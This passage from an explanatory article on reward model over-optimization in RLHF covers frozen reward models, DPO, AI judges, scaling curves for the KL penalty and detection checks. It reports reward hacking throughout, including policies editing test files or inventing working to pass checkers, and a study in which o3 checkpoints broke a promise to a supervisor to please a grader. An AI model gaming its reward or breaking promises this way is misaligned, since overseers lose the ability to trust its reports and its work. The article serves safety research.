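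The Atari experiments show how freezing the reward model can do harm. Ibarz and colleagues started agents on recordings of expert play, then trained each agent and its reward model together on nine games. In most runs, a program replaced the human rater and chose between clips by the real game score, so bad labels could not explain a failure. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over the run.

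They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from their first step, which should have made learning easier, but they did not do significantly better on any game than the agents trained alongside a changing reward model. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the total reward the model gave the new agent's play climbed steeply while the game score collapsed.

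The original agents had trained successfully against earlier versions of the same networks. If an agent started to use a loophole during joint training, the rater soon saw clips of that behavior and preferred the alternatives, and the next round of reward model training removed the incentive. Scores sometimes dipped before this happened, especially with noisy labels. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

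Freezing did no such damage in the other six games. The team had added the three affected games because they are hard to explore, and the published curves of rising reward and falling score show only one run per game. A network that scores screen images also differs greatly from one that scores text. The Atari test was harsher than InstructGPT's training in one respect, because no KL penalty kept the agents near a starting policy. It was more lenient in another, because the frozen Atari reward models had already learned from an entire run's worth of behavior, including skilled play, whereas InstructGPT's had learned mostly from responses produced before reinforcement learning began.

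Retraining the reward model between runs, as Stiennon and colleagues did, lets people correct an exploit, but only after the policy has trained on it for a whole run.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the objective in RLHF, reward minus β times KL. The policy that maximizes this objective exactly is

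$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a response's probability is its probability under the reference model, scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c* depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Putting the expression into that loss leaves one that contains only the policy and the reference model:

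$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy's own log-ratio, multiplied by β, now serves as the score and is called the implicit reward. Training needs no rollouts or reinforcement learning, but it can still change the policy substantially. At the common setting of β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 73 per cent requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of about 22,000.

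DPO also over-optimizes, even though it doesn't query a frozen reward model, which suggests that querying one on unfamiliar responses is not the only cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same implicit reward with a different loss. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As they let the policy move further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the policy often did best after only a quarter of the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) groups this inverted U with the one that Gao and colleagues had found for reward models.

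The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length, an obvious shortcut in these data, did not remove the pattern. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was almost unrelated to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which don't determine a single best policy. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two responses equal probability. Each could have a probability of one half, or each could have almost none, with nearly all the probability on the third response, which no rater saw. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of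 possible responses, so many different policies can minimize the loss in the same way.

The mechanism differs from the one in RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. DPO never scores new responses during training, so it cannot encounter and reinforce an overrated one. But both methods generalize from a limited set of comparisons to responses that people did not judge. Dropping the reward model does not remove this weakness, and it leaves developers with no independent scorer to examine. They can compute the implicit reward, but it changes whenever the policy does.

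### Rule-based checks and AI judges

Much reward now comes from programs that check answers or from language models that judge them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these signals share the reward model's basic weakness. Each compresses many aspects of a good response into a low-dimensional score, so responses that differ in ways people care about can receive the same reward. Optimization then favors whichever of them is easiest to produce.

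For example, a checker that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a correct guess followed by invented working, because it doesn't check the reasoning. In programming tasks, a policy with access to the test files can sometimes earn the reward by editing the tests. An AI judge's weaknesses are closer to those of a reward model, because it has the preferences and blind spots of the language model it is built on.

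Wang and colleagues offer this hypothesis as a common explanation for many reported failures. It explains why any signal can fail, but not which signals fail sooner. Programs and reward models make different kinds of errors. A program's rules stay the same throughout training, whatever responses the policy produces, and a person can read them to look for gaps. A reward model's rules are spread over billions of weights and may stop working on responses unlike its training data. It is reasonable to expect a reward model to make more errors that no one foresaw, though a program with an obvious gap can be worse than a good reward model.

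When a check supplies all the reward in a training run, the run optimizes against that check and not against any reward model the developer uses elsewhere. How well this section's heading describes modern training therefore depends on which reward signals developers use.

### What current open-weight models train against

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, often publish detailed accounts of their training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a reasoning stage that covers mathematics, science, code and tool use. In this stage, judge models or automatic evaluation systems mark answers right or wrong. A later stage for general abilities, such as writing, translation and role-play, combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of reward model. Outcome reward models give a whole response one score, much like the classic reward model, while generative reward models are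 language models that write out their evaluations.

The developers' reasons for mixing them match the argument so far. They consider rules precise but limited in what they can express. Outcome reward models give steady scores with little compute but are "more susceptible to reward hacking", because the policy can exploit superficial patterns. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores vary more from one evaluation to the next. The developers don't give a measurement of how much better one kind resists reward hacking than another.

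*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers check science and mathematics answers. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, those verifiers gave results 2 per cent better on average than a rule-based mathematics checker, which gave the developers a practical reason to replace a rule with a learned judge. For tasks with no checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. The developers added a length penalty, which curbed excessive growth in response length during training. They evidently expected this reward model to favour long responses, as reward models have since the Reddit experiments.

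It is unclear from either model's description whether the learned judges stay frozen while the policy trains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a judge that does not stay frozen. DeepSeek's developers use rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, they have replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy network itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria). Reinforcement learning improves the network's judging and answering together, with only a small set of human annotations.

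This removes the fixed target, and the developers report that it makes scoring highly robust, but the same weights now produce the response and score it. In the Atari experiments, the rater kept supplying labels that corrected the reward model as it changed. A judge that improves along with the policy gets such outside correction only to the extent that human annotations or verifiable tasks provide it. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. It is unknown whether this happened in DeepSeek-V4.

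DeepSeek-V4 also differs from InstructGPT in its last training step, on-policy distillation, which has no reward to maximize. Reinforcement learning first trains a set of specialist models, and the final model then learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them on responses it generates itself. GLM-5's training also ends with distillation, from its own earlier checkpoints. Optimization against the reward signals happens in the earlier stages, but a specialist that has learned to exploit a flawed reward can pass that behavior on to the final model.

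*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action. An AI judge scores each prediction on five criteria, and for part of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The developers combine the two signals in a ratio of nine to one and say the program reduces reward hacking of the judge's scores. If the ratio is a weighting of two scores that both run up to 25, a prediction that fails the check can still outscore one that passes. A failing prediction with full marks from the judge would earn 22.5, while a passing one with four out of five on every criterion would earn 20.5.

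*RARE* (2026) keeps a judge but rewrites its rubric during training. When a criterion no longer separates the policy's responses, it replaces that criterion with one that tests a remaining difference in quality. It also revises shared rubrics from time to time. The number of criteria and the maximum points for each stay the same, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. This keeps some of the stability of a frozen reward while the content of the reward changes.

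### Where the claim holds

The claim that training pushes hardest against the reward model is true of a pipeline like InstructGPT's, where one frozen network supplies all the reward apart from the KL penalty. It is partly true of GLM-5, where outcome reward models are used alongside rules and generative judges in the general stage but have no stated role in the reasoning stage. It does not apply to DPO or to DeepSeek-V4, which has no separate reward model. In every system here that uses reinforcement learning, though, training pushes hardest against whatever supplies the reward, and if that is a learned signal that is no longer updated, its errors stay uncorrected.

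It makes sense to look for errors in the reward model because an error there can change the policy's behavior across thousands of prompts, while an error in the value network tends to correct itself. Freezing the reward model leaves its errors in place but also makes them easier to study, since an error that a developer finds before training will still be there in the same form at the end. The developer can use the frozen model to score saved rollouts from any point in the run without new human labels, and the same response will get the same score each time. If the reward model trains alongside the policy, the developer has to save copies of it along the way and repeat the tests on each one, because a result from the first week may no longer describe the model in use by the third.

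## Measuring how far the score can be pushed before quality falls

To measure over-optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimization the two were anti-correlated.

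The team published samples from a policy about 250 nats from the SFT model. The summaries keep the rough gist of each post, but the policy fitted every post into a template that scored well. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary says he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The summaries of posts about a landlord who won't repair a fridge and a roommate who pockets rent follow almost the same pattern. Somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise offer, this is "negatively effecting" several areas of life, and the summary ends with an insult and a plea for help.

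Another of the team's tests suggests that the plea for help came from a flaw in the reward model. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34 per cent of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 74.5 per cent of the time. The over-optimized policy had trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model, which may well have had the same flaw.

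Ordinary training also made responses harder for the reward model to rank. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7 per cent of pairs sampled from the SFT model and 62.3 per cent of pairs from the finished policy. Agreement between labelers fell by a similar amount, from about 71 to about 60 per cent, so much of the drop probably came from pairs that were harder to judge rather than from new errors by the reward model. A fall in accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence of over-optimization unless someone also checks how well people agree on the same pairs.

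### A large reward model in place of the judges

Each point on a human-judged curve takes many comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs for a single reward model. Gao and colleagues wanted dozens of curves, so they replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold score. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

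They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score along the way. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place, and they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For PPO they had to estimate it from samples. For best-of-n there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used:

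$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The expression above comes from ranking all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score. If a fraction *u* of them score below a given response, keeping the best of *n* multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. A response at the very top becomes *n* times as likely, while one in the middle quickly becomes very unlikely as *n* grows. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives the expression. It assumes that no two responses tie, so the true divergence is a little smaller when the same response can come up twice.

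By this formula, the best of 16 responses is 1.8 nats from the starting policy, the best of 1,000 is 5.9, and the best of 60,000 is 10.0. KL grows slowly because each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

### Two curves and their peaks

KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. Two formulas fitted the results:

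$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

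$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, d^*$$

The example in the table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | *d* | Responses needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
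|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | **1.00** | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.3 billion | −0.54 | **1.08** |
| 100 | 10 | Out of reach | – | 0.47 |
| 148 | 12.2 | Out of reach | – | 0.00 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and has lost its whole gain by 16. Reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats and loses its whole gain only at 148. For any coefficients, doubling *d* from its value at the peak removes the entire gain from best-of-n and about 39 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

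This overstates the danger of best-of-n, because going twice as far takes so many more samples. In the example, a developer who samples 1,500 responses instead of the ideal 150 still gets a gold score of about 0.94. It is easier to go too far with reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows in proportion to the steps, and a run that lasts twice as long as it should goes about twice as far.

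Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after sampling up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it by sampling up to 60,000. It still fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data they already had. But sampling sixty times as many responses only raises *d* from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30 per cent. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because the team chose it after trying several alternatives on the full data. That formula also can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

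The proxy score was hard to fit with a simple formula. It grew roughly in proportion to *d*, but straight-line fits extrapolated badly. This is awkward for developers because the proxy score is the one they can see in a real training run.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. A KL of 10 nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with human judges, who rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good at the same average reward,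 even though the PPO policy was further from the SFT model.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model and let only β shrink as the models grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small reductions have a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the peak gold score from 1.08 to 1.48 and moves it from 20 nats to 55.

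More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 comparisons. Guessing gives 0.693. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do clearly better than chance, though the team warns that some of OpenAI's other internal results disagreed.

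The team also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or through the amount of training data. They found weak support for this. It looks doubtful as a general rule, because in later experiments by Wen and colleagues, reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

Policy size mattered least. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it rules out a large effect over a fivefold range but is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times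 larger.

### A repeat with newer models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the experiment with newer models and proposes one. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 provides the gold score. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The team sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts, enough for best-of-n to reach 8 nats.

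The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000.

The rule comes from a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The first of the model's two limits is that a policy with a KL divergence of *K* nats from its starting point cannot have raised average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however accurately the reward model measures quality. This explains why quality at first rises with the square root of KL. For instance, picking the best of 16 responses moves the policy about 1.8 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is 1.77.

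The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best response it has information on, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log *N*. If *p* is the fraction of those responses that suit a given prompt, the two limits together are

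$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* passes the logarithm of the number of comparisons, more optimization cannot help, because the data hold no more information about which responses are good. A developer can therefore let the policy move only a constant amount further each time the number of comparisons doubles.

The assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about other responses is unrealistic, because a reward model is meant to generalize, but the rule still fitted well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, while a rule based on the square root of *M* explained 80 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the two logarithmic rules are hard to distinguish for that proxy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted measurably better. The rule also held,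 with a looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

The same smooth curve covers the range from 600 comparisons upward, so a threshold at 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues saw is unlikely here. Newer starting models may need fewer examples before they begin to improve. However, the larger datasets also had more varied prompts, which may explain some of the benefit. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000.

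The experiment supports the idea that the data sets a limit, but it tells us less about the fall in quality beyond the peak. The formula gives a ceiling but doesn't predict a decline. The team also approximated reinforcement learning rather than training a policy with it. They reweighted the sampled responses by their proxy scores, which gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

### Evidence on the KL penalty

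The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimization, so Gao and colleagues tested it by repeating one PPO run with several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. At any given distance, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, but the additional points did not reflect any real quality.

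Stopping early is useful if the run would otherwise continue past the peak in quality, but a developer could get the same policy by saving checkpoints and choosing the right one. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO's clipping, which indirectly slows the policy's movement, also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, and the team could not explain why.

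*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Early stopping would also produce this result, because nothing kept the run without the penalty from continuing past the point where quality peaks. A fair test would compare the two policies at the same distance from the initial policy.

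A result on reference resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that only distance matters. In a reset, a team makes the current policy the new reference model partway through training. In theory, this should be the same as using a weaker penalty. Training a stage to the exact optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty, as in the derivation of DPO. After *k* stages the factor is $e^{kr/\beta}$, which a single stage with a penalty of β/*k* would also give.

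The reward model's scores roughly matched this argument's prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single stage. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes, which a calculation of the final optimum leaves out. If that is right, two policies with similar proxy scores can differ in quality because training took different paths, and a penalty that changes the path could do more than stop the run early.

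### When a KL penalty can fail completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty can, in principle, protect against a flawed reward model. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and whether the penalty can help depends on how common extreme errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially as the value rises, while in a heavy-tailed one, such as share returns, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

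A policy can raise its average proxy score by at least one point by drawing 1 per cent of its responses from the rare ones that score above 100, or 0.1 per cent from those above 1,000. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy if that policy exceeds a score of *t* with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light one).

| Minimum score | Share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
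|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain in average score stays the same. At least 99 per cent of the policy's responses are unchanged, so if the high scores come from errors, true quality has not improved. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however large the gain and however small the permitted KL. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. With light tails, a small KL allows only a small gain. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

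To find out which case applies, the team scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores for real responses looked close to a bell curve. An automated search found some token sequences that Starling scores too highly, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Neither method can rule out rare extremes among more than 10^2000 possible sequences, but ordinary reward models do not appear to have the heavy tails that would make a KL penalty useless.

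Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. The features a reward model overrates may be ones people dislike, like the pleading and insults in the Reddit summaries.

Even errors that average out to zero can do harm if their size depends on quality. In one of the paper's examples, errors are large for responses of middling quality and absent for all others. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so strong optimization produces a policy of average quality. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

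*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that increases more sharply when a policy makes a rare response much more likely. With the second-order version, the three policies in the heavy-tailed column would have divergences of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 nats, so the penalty for the trick would grow as the scores became more extreme. In the paper's experiments, stronger versions of the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores closer together than KL did. Those experiments used artificially constructed heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the reward model, so they show how the penalty would behave if the problem arose.

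### Four ways for a measure to fail

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects. It has four types, and answer length can illustrate the first three.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy score contains noise, and selecting high scores also selects lucky noise | Some long answers score well by chance | Gold score rises more slowly than proxy score; lowers α |
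| Causal | A feature accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information | Much the same as regressional |
| Extremal | A relationship that held in the training data breaks down beyond it | Longer answers were better in the training data, but very long ones are worse | Gold score eventually falls; the β term |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | A policy works out what the scorer checks and satisfies only that | Not present in these experiments |

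Regressional effects alone can't make quality peak and then fall, at least when quality and noise both follow bell curves, as in Wen and colleagues' calculation. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mostly from extremal effects. If they are right, the steady decline of β as reward models get larger means that larger models stay reliable further from their training data.

The match between types and terms is an interpretation, because the team did not measure each effect separately. But it fits the Reddit summaries, which were unlike anything people had compared. It is also compatible with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, since errors that appear only in strange, bad responses are not independent of quality.

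The interpretation also suggests a different remedy for each part. Cleaner labels should reduce the noise behind the regressional part, while the extremal part needs labels on the unfamiliar responses the policy has begun to produce.

### What the synthetic judge leaves out

The gold model in these experiments only approximates human judgement. One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the winning response was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, an answer about tornadoes won, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the winner described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

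Averaging the curves over many prompts reduces noise, but it doesn't correct the gold model's errors. If the gold model overrates some answers that people would reject, the gold score can keep rising after people would judge the answers to be getting worse. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments also share the gold model's architecture and learned from its labels, so they probably share some of its mistakes, which then appear as quality in the curves. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between what labelers choose and what people want. A peak measured this way is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of how far the score can be pushed than as a safe limit.

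Because the Reddit experiment used human judges, it shows that the rise and fall are not artifacts of a synthetic judge, but not that the two formulas hold for human preferences.

### Policies that respond to what they think is rewarded

Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies can deliberately manipulate the proxy. Their policies found high-scoring responses only by chance, but a policy that could predict how its responses would be scored could exploit a weakness it had never sampled.

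*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking, a precondition of such manipulation. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that simply does what they want.

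The team therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model favors the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how an AI model responds, so they give the model no response to imitate. Training the model to hold the belief, instead of stating it in the prompt, also makes the model less likely to recognize a test.

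To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning.

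They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

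A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. Training changed how strongly the belief about the grader could suppress it. The gap also widened from the early checkpoint to the late one on a separate task about falsifying reports.

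Models trained to reward hack also shifted more toward the grader's preference. On one coding-style choice, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points, so the difference was in the same direction but much smaller.

The grader in the invented documents is an automated code checker, not a learned reward model, and the models could not search it for errors. The experiments measure whether a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded, which falls short of manipulating the scorer. Still, the policies that Gao and colleagues studied were too weak for deliberate strategies of this kind, and o3 is no longer a recent model.

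Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. A developer training a model like that cannot rely on a curve measured on a weaker policy to predict where the gold score will peak, and has to keep measuring that score throughout training.

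## Checking the reward model from its scores and the policy's outputs

A real training run has no gold score. It produces curves of the proxy score and the KL divergence, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither shows when quality starts to fall. The proxy score rises because training optimizes it, and KL can stay within its limit throughout. The paper adds that production teams often skip separate evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

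Four checks can fill part of this gap without looking inside the reward model.

| Check | What it needs | How often a team can usually afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score against KL | Numbers that training already computes | Every step |
| Response length and repeated phrases | Saved rollouts and a script that counts words | Every step |
| Held-out reward model | A second reward model and time to score saved rollouts | Every few dozen steps |
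| Fresh human judgments | Raters and new comparisons | A few checkpoints |

### Proxy score against KL

Early in training, the proxy score usually rises in proportion to the square root of KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw this in all their runs at Anthropic and suggest a reason. The starting policy is not at a peak of the reward, so a small change of size δ raises the score by an amount proportional to δ, while KL grows with δ². A plot of the score against √KL therefore starts as a straight line. If the score later rises above that line, the policy may have found a source of reward that takes little KL to reach, like the rare flaw that best-of-n sampling picks out.

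The line is only a rough guide. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the relationship looked weak for smaller models. Developers also watch KL because, as Lambert mentions, a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

The average score can rise even when training is going wrong. In one PPO run in *Secrets of RLHF*, the score rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring answers to be better. The distribution of scores had changed shape and developed a long tail, which a plot of the average doesn't show. The failed policy's responses were also uniformly longer and had lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable.

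Bai and colleagues compared their policy's scores with those of the responses used to train the reward model, separately for prompts that tested helpfulness and prompts that tried to provoke harmful answers. The policy scored within the usual range on the helpfulness prompts. On the others, it scored at the extreme upper end, where the reward model had seen few examples. A single average over all the prompts would have hidden this difference. Many early policies had learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. High scores also deserve less trust in general, because the team's reward models ranked pairs less accurately when both responses scored highly.

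This check misses exploits that have little effect on total KL. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy adopting a sycophantic tone. The check can also raise a false alarm when responses get longer, because KL adds up over tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response contributes 20 nats and a 400-token response contributes 40, although the policy has moved no further at each token. Dividing total KL by the number of tokens shows whether length explains the rise.

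### Response length and repeated phrases

Reward models often learn to favor length, so training commonly makes responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that PPO made outputs clearly longer in every setting tested, and *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reported that average length and average score rose together early in PPO. A developer can group responses of similar length and check whether scores still improve within each group. If they don't, the overall improvement came mostly from longer responses.

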